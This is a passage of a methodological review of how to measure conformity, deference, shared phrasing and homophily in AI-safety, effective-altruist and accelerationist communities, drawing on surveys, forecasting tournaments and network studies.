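The main data from paired questions come from two surveys of about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, which the company AE Studio ran in 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers both groups, while *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers only the researchers. In the table below, longtermist causes are those that aim to improve the distant future.

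| Group | Question | What members thought | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | How promising is work on AI and existential risk? (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.43 |
| Effective altruists | Should longtermist causes be the main focus? | About 25% agreed | More than 40% would agree |
| Alignment researchers | Will AGI arrive within five years? | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
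| Alignment researchers | Are alignment work and advancing AI capabilities incompatible? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Alignment researchers | Will there be significant progress on alignment before AGI? | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |
| Alignment researchers | Which research directions are most promising? | Evaluations and interpretability | The same |

AE Studio compared these mismatches to the false consensus effect, but pluralistic ignorance fits better. Effective altruists who projected their own views onto others would have predicted something close to 3.84. The surveyed researchers also overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were, which could discourage the less alarmed from speaking up.

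Some of the gap could come from the wording of the question. Suppose 60 members rate a cause 5 and 40 rate it 2. The average is 3.8, but someone who knows this could reasonably say that "the community as a whole" rates it 5. Wording probably isn't the main explanation, because most effective altruists called AI risk "somewhat promising" (a 4) and predicted that the community would call it "very promising" (a 5). AE Studio suggested that future surveys ask people to predict the whole distribution of answers.

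Members can also misjudge a group without anyone hiding an opinion. AE Studio noticed that funding matched effective altruists' predictions of the community's views better than it matched their own views, so they may have inferred what the community believed from where the money went. Researchers may have predicted the ranking of research directions so well because they can see what their colleagues work on. They can't see private forecasts about AGI, and the people who write most about it may be those who expect it soonest. According to AE Studio's language-model summary of their written answers, researchers described their community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders, but the surveys didn't ask whether anyone had kept a view to themselves.

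### Whether the respondents were typical

AE Studio recruited almost all its participants through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible one. One critic quit the alignment survey because it was long and asked irrelevant questions, and suspected that those who finished it were mostly junior people who valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work, 75% had been doing it for more than a year and 18% were helping to lead an organisation. It added that a $40 donation for 15 minutes amounted to $160 an hour.

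Those are good answers to the suggestion that the respondents weren't real researchers, but seniority still affected the results. A participant who filtered the public data found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio said its key results still held after this kind of filtering.

A more serious problem is that AE Studio's survey of effective altruists conflicts with the movement's larger, recurring survey. AE Studio's respondents preferred global health and animal welfare to AI. A researcher on the larger survey objected that respondents to that survey rated AI risk almost level with global poverty and well above animal welfare. Those who worked for effective altruist organisations rated AI risk and biosecurity highest. If the larger survey is right, members may have predicted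 their community's views correctly, and AE Studio's figure for how highly they actually rated AI may be too low.

AE Studio's donation records support the objection. Of the 164 effective altruists whose choices they list, 81 chose an animal charity or fund and only 17 chose the Long-Term Future Fund. People may give to causes they consider short of money, but the large share who chose animal causes suggests that the sample contained too many animal advocates.

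AE Studio replied that it had surveyed only people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, and had asked how "promising" causes were, not how much money they should get. The critic answered that "promising" might suggest a young cause with room to grow. AE Studio's heading originally said that effective altruists had "lukewarm" views about longtermism, but the company eventually changed it to say that they were not "collectively aligned" about it. The alignment researchers' mistake about AGI is the stronger evidence of pluralistic ignorance because it doesn't depend on this dispute.

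No one seems to have repeated either survey. In February 2026, 22% of the summit's guests gave at least an even chance of AGI by 2030, so most of these safety leaders still didn't expect it that soon. But the organisers didn't ask guests to predict the others' answers, so we can't tell whether the misjudgement has lasted.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their own forecasts and predicted one another's. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who predicted others' forecasts most accurately gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that people who understand others' views well have better judgement in general, which leads them to lower estimates.

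The result could also come from the scoring. Suppose the median forecast is 1% and everyone assumes the median equals their own estimate. A participant at 0.01% will be wrong by about one percentage point and a participant at 20% by 19 points, so the first looks like the better judge although both made the same mistake. Measured in odds, the first is wrong by a factor of about 100 and the second by a factor of about 25. Superforecasters, who gave lower estimates, were also less likely to drop out than experts, so low estimates were closer to what most of the remaining participants thought. A better analysis would test for the relationship within each group and on both scales.

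Skill at predicting opinions may not carry over to predicting events. The institute is testing whether it does, but the long-range questions won't resolve for decades. A commenter noted that several forecasters who had done well in Scott Alexander's contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters might have been influenced by the same community.

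### Deference to Yudkowsky

A community can also have little dissent because its members trust the same person. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that many people in the safety community gave Yudkowsky's risk estimates too much weight. He accepted that Yudkowsky had developed many of the original arguments and had perhaps thought about them longer than anyone else. But he wrote that at each stage of his career Yudkowsky had made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions about technology, including an early one that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

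Garfinkel saw evidence of deference in the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's destruction as almost certain. The post contained no substantial new arguments, so readers seemed to be responding to Yudkowsky's confidence. That is plausible, but a famous author's change of tone would attract attention even from readers who didn't change their own estimates. Surveying readers before and after the post could have shown whether their estimates changed.

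One critic replied that breaking new ground leads to a mixed record, and that people without such a record have usually made no bold claims. On this view, readers should take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously without adopting his exact probabilities. The critic also cited the effective altruism community's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as evidence in his favour. But if Garfinkel is right about deference, some of that shift happened because people deferred to Yudkowsky, so that part isn't a reason to defer to him.

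Another participant objected that exact probabilities matter to anyone choosing between causes. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity has lasting value only if AI doesn't end humanity anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI therefore halves the value of that work, a 95% chance divides it by 20, and a 99.99% chance divides it by 10,000.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's strengths against the failed predictions, and that his examples were "cherry-picked", as he had said in the post. One commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed such a post, but others thought that banning it would do more harm to the community. People argued openly, and critics of Yudkowsky joined in on both sides, so deference had not made him immune to criticism.

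The exchange also suggested a way to measure deference. Some people state the probability they reach from the arguments alone, while others adjust it to account for the views of people they respect. If surveys collect only adjusted numbers, members may defer to people who are themselves deferring to someone else. A survey could ask for both numbers. If the adjusted estimates were much closer together than the unadjusted ones, and closest to those of one or two prominent people, deference would be a likely reason for the lack of dissent.

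## Measuring shared phrasing

People who defer to the same few writers may also pick up their words. Shared wording is easy to find because forums and social media record what people wrote and when. But people use the same words for many reasons, and only some involve conformity.

### Terms, labels and copied arguments

Technical terms save time. "Instrumental convergence" replaces a sentence of explanation, and "open weights" describes models whose trained parameters anyone can download. People who discuss these subjects need the terms whether or not they agree, so shared technical vocabulary is weak evidence of conformity.

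People use labels and slogans to show which side they belong to. Accelerationists urge one another to "accelerate" and call cautious people "decels", short for decelerationists. According to The New Atlantis, some of the movement's well-known supporters add "e/acc" to their online names to show solidarity, and bayeslord wrote of wanting "the apocalyptoids" to lose. Using a label may win approval from one's own side, so labels are relevant to normative conformity. They don't show how someone formed a view, since a person can reach a conclusion alone and adopt the label later.

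Copied arguments are the best evidence that a view came from the group. Repeating a good argument can be reasonable, so the incidental details matter most. If 30 people defend a claim with the same odd analogy and the same outdated figure, they probably didn't work it out separately.

Some phrases, such as "P(doom)", are hard to classify. It is a short name for a probability, but it is also slang that marks the speaker as someone who follows the debate. Familiarity with safety jargon in Field's survey was ambiguous in the same way. It helps to check whether opponents use a phrase seriously. People on both sides give P(doom) figures, but someone who favours caution has little reason to call themselves a "decel".

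### Finding a camp's distinctive phrases

A researcher should start with texts that are as similar as possible apart from the author's camp. For example, they should compare optimists' posts on X about a particular bill with pessimists' posts on X about the same bill from the same months. Comparing X posts with LessWrong essays would mostly show differences between short and long writing. The researcher should then delete reposts, quotations and duplicate messages, because otherwise one popular post could count as hundreds of people choosing the same words.

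The next step is to find the words that one camp uses unusually often. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) uses US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000 to show why simple counts fail. Subtracting one party's rate of using each word from the other's put common words such as "to" and "the" near the top. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for variants of "baby".

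Their solution, weighted log-odds, takes account of how much evidence there is for each word:

1. Add some imaginary text to each camp's real text, with every word as common as it is in a large background sample. This pulls the estimates for rare words towards "no difference".
2. Calculate each camp's odds of using the word, and take the difference between their logarithms:

   d = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

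Here y is the number of times a camp used the word, n is the camp's total word count, a is the number of imaginary uses of the word and A is the total number of imaginary words.
3. Estimate the variance of d, which is roughly 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a).
4. Divide d by the square root of the variance to get a z-score. For any single word, a score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance.

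Suppose each camp has written 100,000 words about AI regulation, and the researcher adds 10,000 imaginary words to each.

| Word | Optimists' uses | Safety community's uses | Imaginary uses | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 4,900 | 500 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| decel | 48 | 8 | 2 | 1.61 | 4.6 |
| Icarus | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 1.6 |

For "decel", the adjusted counts are 50 and 10, so d is almost exactly ln 5, or 1.61. The variance is 1/50 + 1/10 = 0.12, its square root is 0.35, and z is 4.6. "The" has the largest gap in raw counts and "Icarus" has the largest d, but only "decel" clearly distinguishes the camps. In the Senate speeches, the same weighting showed that Republicans emphasized the baby and Democrats emphasized the woman and her rights.

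The calculation counts every use of a word as separate evidence, but one prolific author can supply most of the uses. If a single optimist wrote "decel" 40 times, the rest of the camp used it only eight times, as often as the safety community. The researcher should limit how much text each author contributes. Shuffling provides a null model, as it does for survey answers, but here the researcher randomly reassigns authors to camps, keeping each author's text together. Shuffling also accounts for the large number of words tested.

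### Comparing people who already agree

Distinctive words show that two camps write differently, but not that members of a camp copy one another. To look for copying, a researcher can count how many pairs of authors share a long, unusual sequence of words. Long sequences are better evidence than single words because they give writers more chances to diverge. For example, if an argument has five points where a writer could choose any of three equally natural wordings, two people writing it separately have a 1 in 243 chance of making the same five choices.

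Pairs from the same camp will usually share more phrasing than pairs from opposite camps because they defend the same position. A better comparison is with people who hold the camp's view but don't belong to it, such as independent sceptics about AI risk. If 12% of pairs within an accelerationist group share an unusual sequence of words, compared with 3% of pairs of independent sceptics and 2% of pairs from opposite camps, agreement can explain only a small part of the group's similarity.

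Software that compares the meanings of texts is less suitable for this test because it will rate two different paraphrases of an argument as similar, and so measure agreement instead of copying.

A researcher could also look for social reinforcement directly. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) models topic and style separately and examines how a community's language relates to the reception its posts get. The same approach could show whether LessWrong posts in the forum's usual style score higher than posts that make the same points in plainer words. Higher scores would give members a reason to sound alike, though regular readers may simply find familiar wording easier to follow.

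### Who used the phrase first

Dates can help show whether people brought a phrase with them or learned it from the group. Someone who wrote about "decels" before any contact with accelerationists can't have learned the word by talking to them, though they may have read it somewhere.

*Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes a study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues of two beer-review forums, whose members first moved towards the forum's language and later stopped adapting as it continued to change. The first months after joining are therefore the best time to look for influence. A veteran who doesn't use the latest slang isn't necessarily independent, because they may have conformed to the slang of an earlier year. The survey also cites several studies in which members of online communities came to write "I" less and "we" more, a sign of influence that doesn't depend on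 jargon.

Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, tested how far people adopt a group's language across 112 Reddit communities with about 84,000 users. They compared three statistical models. In the full-conformity model, people write entirely in the language of the community they are posting in. In the no-conformity model, they write only in the language of communities they used the month before. The mixed model combines the two. The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on new comments, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, so lower is better. The mixed model scored 659, the full-conformity model 735 and the no-conformity model 822.

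Most of the mixed model's lead over full conformity comes from August 2018, one of the seven months. In the other six, the gap was at most about 15 points. Adopting the local language therefore explains most of what the models could predict, and habits from elsewhere usually add little.

But people can adopt a forum's language without adopting its views. In a separate analysis of nine communities, Koshy and colleagues found the most local language in those with specialised topics and strict rules, such as r/AskHistorians, where answers must be direct and well sourced. A forum about AI alignment would probably have a lot of local language too, even if its members disagreed with one another.

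In seven of the nine communities, people used more local language after their first five comments. Part of such a difference can arise without anyone changing how they write, if people who use less local language leave sooner. If half of a forum's newcomers write 60% of their words in its style and the other half write 20%, the average is 40%. It rises to 60% if the second half leave. Koshy and colleagues mention earlier research that links staying in a community with being similar to its long-time users, so this is a realistic danger. Following the same people over time avoids this problem.

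### Labels that spread through contact

Identity labels can spread in a similar way. *Online interaction and identity cue adoption* (2026) covers about 63 million Twitter profiles and 292 million interactions. The researchers matched users who had interacted with people displaying a particular hashtag in their profiles with similar users who hadn't. The users with such contacts were substantially more likely to add the hashtag to their own profiles later. The likelihood rose with the number of contacts who displayed it, though each additional contact made less difference.

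The association was strongest for fan communities and weakest for political hashtags. It's unclear which of these "e/acc" resembles more, since it stands for a position on policy but spreads largely through jokes and memes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations. Someone who has just become interested in accelerationism may both start replying to its members and add the label, even if the replies have no effect. A study could check this by testing whether people who will contact e/acc accounts next month are already more likely to add the label this month. If they are, growing interest explains at least part of the link.

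A label needs more than exposure to spread. *The Role of Network and Identity in the Diffusion of Hashtags* (2024) describes a theory of why hashtags from Black Twitter, a community that discusses Black culture, mostly stay within it. According to this theory, members see the hashtags more often, and outsiders who see them tend not to use the ones that don't express their own identity. Safety researchers likewise often see "decel" without adopting it.

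In *Profile Update*, Choi, Romero and Jurgens (2023) found that Twitter users who added an identity to their profile later posted more in language that matched it. A researcher could check whether people start repeating a camp's arguments about AI risk before or after they add its label. If they usually start afterwards, that would suggest that people join a camp before they learn the reasons for its views.

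### Other reasons for using the same words

Even when its timing suggests conformity, a shared phrase can have another explanation. The most common is a shared topic, since anyone who writes about shutting down an AI is likely to mention an off switch. Monroe and colleagues therefore separated speeches by topic before comparing parties. They also tested one of their methods on speeches congratulating sports teams, where it correctly found almost no partisan words. A study of AI camps could run a similar test on members' posts about films or cooking. If the camps' wording differs as much in those posts as in posts about AI, the method is probably picking up differences in age, nationality or profession.

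Many people can learn the same phrase in the same week from shared news sources, which may already reflect one camp's language. In a rough count for 1999 and 2000, Monroe and colleagues found that National Public Radio's odds of using Democratic rather than Republican terms about tax were about 63% higher than Fox News's. A listener could have learned either party's vocabulary without meeting any of its members. Researchers can reduce this problem by excluding phrases that appeared in widely read articles shortly before people began using them.

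Jointly signed letters have a similar effect. After the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, even people who rejected it had to write about the "risk of extinction" to explain why. Researchers should remove the text of such letters, and recognisable quotations from them, from the sample.

Some groups agree on which phrases to use. Monroe and colleagues give "death tax" and "marriage penalty" as famous examples of language that a party coordinated. A campaigner who repeats an agreed phrase may have reached the underlying view independently and use the phrase only because they think it persuades people. Coordinated phrases tend to appear in many places at once, whereas imitated phrases should spread from person to person.

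A newer problem is that two strangers who ask the same language model to defend the same opinion may well get similar sentences. Using only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoids this, but it leaves only six months of writing from after accelerationists announced their movement. For later text, a researcher could ask the popular models to argue each position hundreds of times and discard any phrases that keep coming up.

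### Hostile labels on Reddit

No published study seems to directly compare the wording of accelerationist and safety writing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study, and it covers hostile language about AI. It uses 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two host debates between the sides and four discuss AI in general.

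Three researchers judged a sample of 766 posts by hand, counting a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. They then tested eight language models against these judgements and used the best, GPT-5.4-mini, to label the roughly 336,000 posts that remained after they removed deleted and very short ones. In the test, the model caught 79% of the toxic posts, and 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic.

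| Type of community | Toxic posts | Most common target |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2% of toxic posts) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The 21 polarised communities together had a rate of 30.0%, nearly seven times that of the general communities. The gap between the pro-AI and anti-AI communities is much less certain. Rates varied so widely within each side that the gap was not statistically significant when each community counted as one data point, so the study is poor evidence that either side is more hostile.

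Zhang and colleagues list several hostile labels that have spread with the conflict, including "AI bros" for people who promote AI, "clanker" for AI systems and "cogsucker" for people attached to chatbots. Three of the communities, r/ShitAIBrosSay, r/clankers and r/cogsuckers, are named after these labels. But toxicity doesn't measure shared phrasing, because someone can invent a new insult or use a common label mildly. The high toxicity rates may also be due to sorting, since angry people have more reason to join a forum devoted to the conflict.

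These communities also differ a lot from optimist camps and safety communities. Many of them argue about AI-generated art, and the largest pro-AI one is r/DefendingAIArt. An illustrator who hates image generators may think talk of extinction is hype, and a safety researcher may use AI every day. r/AIDangers is the closest match to the safety communities, but it supplied only 1,467 of the 41,447 anti-AI posts in the final sample. r/singularity, where many people look forward to very advanced AI, counts as a general community.

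The same archives could still support a better test of shared labels. A researcher could find people who post in both polarised and general communities and compare their language in each. Someone who writes "clanker" only among fellow opponents of AI is probably adjusting to the audience. If they began using it everywhere soon after joining the polarised community, the group is more likely to have changed how they talk about AI in general.

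## Measuring whether people connect mainly with their own side

People pick up a group's phrases and opinions mostly from those they are in contact with. Researchers can study this contact by drawing a network of people and the ties between them, then counting how many ties join people from the same camp. The tendency to connect with one's own side, called homophily, shows how much opportunity there is for influence, but it doesn't prove that influence occurred, since people may seek out contacts who already agree with them.

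### What a tie means

| Tie | What it usually shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Whose posts someone has chosen to see | People also follow opponents to keep an eye on them |
| Repost | Approval of a post | Some reposts are ironic, and people who only read leave no trace |
| Reply or mention | Contact | The contact may be friendly or hostile |
| Co-authorship | Work done together | Colleagues can disagree about AI risk |
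| Shared employer or funder | Similar surroundings and incentives | The two people may never have met |

Whom people follow depends on much besides their opinions. *Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined follower ties among 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records. Living near each other was the best predictor of a tie, and political party played a relatively minor role. Geography could therefore make accelerationists and safety researchers look well connected if both cluster around San Francisco, or divided if one camp lives mostly elsewhere.

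Co-authorship is easier to interpret, but papers with many authors dominate the count. A paper with two authors creates one tie, while a paper with 20 authors creates 190, one for every pair. *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (2024) shows that total homophily is an average of the homophily at each group size, weighted by the number of ties at that size. Suppose 20-author papers supply two-thirds of the ties and have a homophily of 0.9, while two-author papers supply the rest and have a homophily of 0.2. The total is 0.67, although a few large teams may account for most of it. Separate figures for large and small teams are therefore worth reporting.

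### Correcting for chance

A raw percentage means little without the sizes of the camps. In a network of 900 pessimists and 100 optimists who connect at random, 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of ties will join people from the same camp. The usual correction is

h = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the share of ties within camps and "expected" is the share that random mixing would produce. A score of 0 means random mixing, 1 means that no ties cross between camps, and a negative score means that people connect with the other side more than chance predicts. If 82% of ties stay within camps, h is 0 in the lopsided network but 0.64 in a network with two camps of 500.

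The same formula works for a single camp if "expected" is that camp's share of the population. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) applies it to citations. One class of scientific papers made up 8% of the sample, but 69% of that class's analysed citations went to papers in the same class, a score of 0.67. Another class made up 32% of the sample and 49% of its citations went to its own papers, a score of 0.26.

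Adding up the squared shares of people assumes that everyone has the same number of ties. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) describes a common alternative, which uses each group's share of the ties. Suppose two camps each have 500 members, but the optimists are more active and have 80% of all tie ends. Random mixing would then put 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of ties within camps. If 68% of the observed ties are also within camps, a researcher who counts people gets a score of 0.36, and one who counts tie ends gets 0.

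A camp's relative size can also distort a score calculated for that camp alone. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) simulated two groups that were equally active and had the same preference for their own kind, and found that the single-group score was too high for the majority and too low for the minority. A small optimist camp could therefore look more open than a large safety community even if their members behaved identically.

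### Two null models

To test whether a score could be due to chance, researchers compare the real network with thousands of randomised ones. In label shuffling, they keep every tie and reassign the camp labels at random. If the real network has more ties within camps than almost all the shuffled versions, the labels are related to who connects to whom.

Rewiring keeps each person's label but changes who they are tied to. A program picks two ties, such as Ann–Bob and Carol–Dan, and swaps their ends to make Ann–Dan and Carol–Bob. Everyone keeps the same number of ties, so this null model accounts for one camp being more active than the other. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (2021) tested a similar correction on 203 networks, subtracting the average polarisation score of rewired versions from each network's real score. Every corrected measure distinguished polarised networks from the rest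 better than the best uncorrected measure did.

Both null models assume that anyone could connect with anyone, but people often write papers with colleagues who work nearby. Shuffling labels only among people with the same employer or speciality gives a stricter test. The size of the score also matters, because in a large network even a slight preference for one's own side will be statistically significant.

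### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used these methods to compare two research communities. They describe AI safety as dealing with problems such as deceptive systems and existential risk, and AI ethics as dealing with present harms such as bias. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that came from a safety list rather than an ethics list, and combined the scores of each author's papers into an author score. They called authors "pure" if their papers matched keywords from only one list. The author network included the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

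Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same community. There were 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, so the correction for chance is:

- expected = (1,233/2,236)² + (1,003/2,236)² = 0.505
- h = (0.831 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.66

This assumes that the 83.1% covers only ties among pure authors and that authors on both sides have equal numbers of ties. Two other results help check these assumptions. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with one another, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. These figures fit the 83.1% if, out of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Safety authors then have about 55% of the tie ends, so the expected figure is 50.6% and h is still 0.66.

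That breakdown has no category for ties to a third group. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, matched keywords from both lists. The calculation must have either left these mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the communities.

A more serious problem is that the authors' labels come from the same papers as their ties. Under the rule that Roytburg and Miller describe, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because their joint paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100%, regardless of whom they preferred to work with. Since about 17% of the ties connect safety and ethics authors, the calculation probably used a looser label, such as which list an author matched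 more often.

Even a looser label creates some homophily by itself. Suppose every author writes three papers with partners chosen at random, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author is labeled by the topic of most of their papers. If Ann and Bob write a safety paper together, each has a 75% chance of ending up with the safety label, because only one of their other two papers needs to be about safety. The chance that their labels match is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, instead of 50%. That gives an h of 0.25 even though nobody prefers their own side.

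Label shuffling and rewiring don't correct this, because they start after the authors have been labeled. One solution is to label the two authors in each pair using only papers they didn't write together. Some homophily would probably remain, since 62.5% is well below 83.1%. However, teams that write several papers together would make the artificial part larger than in this example.

### A few bridging authors

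Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two communities depend on a few people to connect them. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors.

But the figure was 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence would exist even if the labels meant nothing. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, as in many fields. The figure was 38.3% in the rewired networks, which suggests that real collaboration depends on hubs more than the authors' numbers of ties would predict. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero, but it did so in both null models too.

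The divide is fairly modest when measured by the distance between authors. Among safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another randomly chosen ethics author.

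Whatever its exact size, this divide is between two communities that both worry about harm from AI, not between optimists and pessimists. Some ethics researchers do think that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. The safety list also includes terms as general as "explainability", "jailbreaking" and "testing", so many of the safety authors may have no strong view about catastrophe. The score of 0.66 doesn't measure how often people in optimist camps work with people in safety communities.

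### Inside AI safety

A smaller project, *What holds AI safety together?*, maps collaboration within AI safety. Two social science PhD students hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Less than a tenth of the authors had several affiliations, but they made up over 60% of those who most often linked others together. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but worked less with outsiders than universities did.

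The students report a chance-corrected score of 0.087 for the network of institutions. If the score refers to the type of institution, as their discussion suggests, then universities, companies and non-profits connect with their own type hardly more often than chance would predict. That would be evidence against a closed circle, at least in terms of where people work.

The single connected network is weaker evidence of openness, because one shared paper can join two otherwise separate camps. The papers average at least nine authors, which makes a connected network likely. The students gave less weight to each tie between co-authors of large papers, but under their formula a 20-author paper still adds as much total weight as about 44 two-author papers.

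The choice of papers matters even more. The students started with landmark papers and then searched for work by prominent researchers, a method that tends to find people who are already connected. They also used reading lists from LessWrong and several academics. Commenters objected that 200 papers was too few, and one pointed out that the fellowship programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185. Fellows may also list their universities as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students were asking for this kind of criticism and plan to compare the map with a larger sample.

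### Reposts about AI on Bluesky

Social media networks include people who never write papers. *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) uses activity on the platform from December 2024 to May 2025 to map repost networks for ten political topics. The AI network had 169,919 users. A language model read up to ten posts that each user had written or reposted and classified the user as for, against or neutral. It classified 72% as neutral and put 27% on one side and 2% on the other.

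Salloum and colleagues describe polarisation over AI as notably low, but their scores are less clear. On an index that compares the density of ties within and between groups, AI scored 0.59, sixth of the ten topics and well above American diversity programmes (0.30). The larger side (27%) had a homophily score of 0.40, which means roughly 56% of its repost ties were with its own side, by the single-camp formula. The smaller side (2%) scored 0.02, which means about 4%. Part of this contrast may come from the distortion that favours larger groups, and the smaller side had very few allies to repost.

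The researchers also used an algorithm to divide the network based only on its ties. For AI, the algorithm found two groups that seldom reposted each other, with an index of 0.94, the highest average for any topic. But neutral users made up 93% of one group and 70% of the other, so something other than opinion, such as profession or an interest in art, probably separated them.

The neutral group may be so large partly because the model mislabeled people. Salloum and colleagues noticed that it often labeled people who posted plain headlines as neutral, and they only spot-checked its labels. As in the Reddit communities, being for or against AI is also different from thinking it could cause extinction.

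### Friendly and hostile ties

Measuring reposts and measuring replies can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same people connect mainly with their own side. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, studied about 420,000 tweets on Zwarte Piet, a Dutch holiday character whom white people traditionally play in blackface. Only 3.5% of retweet ties linked supporters of the tradition with opponents, compared with 64.5% of mention ties.

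Of the users whose side was clear, about 62% were supporters, so random mixing would keep about 53% of ties within a side. If we ignore differences in how active users were, h is 0.93 for retweets and −0.37 for mentions. Users retweeted mostly their own side but mentioned the other side more often than random mixing would predict, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which type of tie they studied.

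Keuchenius and colleagues resolved the conflict with a signed network, which marks each tie as positive or negative. They trained a program on hand-labelled mentions and counted all retweets as positive. The two sides were in frequent contact, but 81.6% of the ties between them were negative, while 96.6% of the ties within a side were positive.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The people labelling the mentions often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program also received each user's predicted side as an input, so it could learn to label a mention hostile just because the two users were on opposite sides. The broad finding is still plausible, since the retweet and mention figures don't depend on that program. A study of AI should hide users' sides from the people and programs that judge tone.

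A much larger body of research also suggests that the method affects the results. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies of whether social media users hear mainly from people who agree with them. It classed 76 as supporting the idea, 27 as mixed and 26 as offering little or no support. Studies that analysed networks usually found echo chambers, while surveys were more likely to find that people saw a variety of views.

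The network studies and the surveys can both be right, because most network studies look at one platform, whereas most of the surveys covered everything people read and watch. An accelerationist might repost only allies on X and still read about AI risk in a newspaper every week. The network studies may also overstate how common echo chambers are, because many focused on contentious events such as elections, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that studies with negative findings may be harder to publish.

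No type of tie reliably exaggerates or hides a divide. One study in the review found that Catalan members of parliament formed separate groups in their network of relations on Twitter but not in their retweets, the reverse of what the Dutch study suggests. Contact with like-minded people may also have little effect on a person's beliefs. In an experiment on Facebook during the 2020 US election, reducing users' exposure to like-minded sources did not measurably change how polarised their beliefs were.

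### The missing network

No published study seems to map follows or replies between accelerationists and safety advocates on X. This is the most important gap in the evidence on homophily, because X remains the AI community's main meeting place (Axios, *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, 2026). Results from Bluesky may not carry over to X.

The closest available data come from Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*. They found activists through Bluesky's "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to one another, and identified 349 accounts from packs that promote AI and 588 from packs that oppose it. On average, accounts in both groups followed about 35 others in their own group, which is about 10% of the pro-AI group and 6% of the anti-AI group.

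Those percentages don't measure homophily, because Huynh and colleagues drew a separate network for each group and didn't report how many follows crossed between them. They did collect the full list of accounts that each member followed or blocked, so someone could calculate h for follows and check whether members mainly block people on the other side. Some of the follows within each group may come from starter packs, though, because the packs encourage people to follow everyone in them.

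Groups with similar numbers of ties can also differ in how much activity spreads through those ties. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model became worldwide news in January 2025, the two groups' immediate reactions were almost equally strong relative to their usual activity. But the statistical model estimated that discussion then spread more readily through follows in the pro-AI group, where it peaked about a day and a half later. These results describe how often people posted about DeepSeek and don't show whether they came to agree about it.

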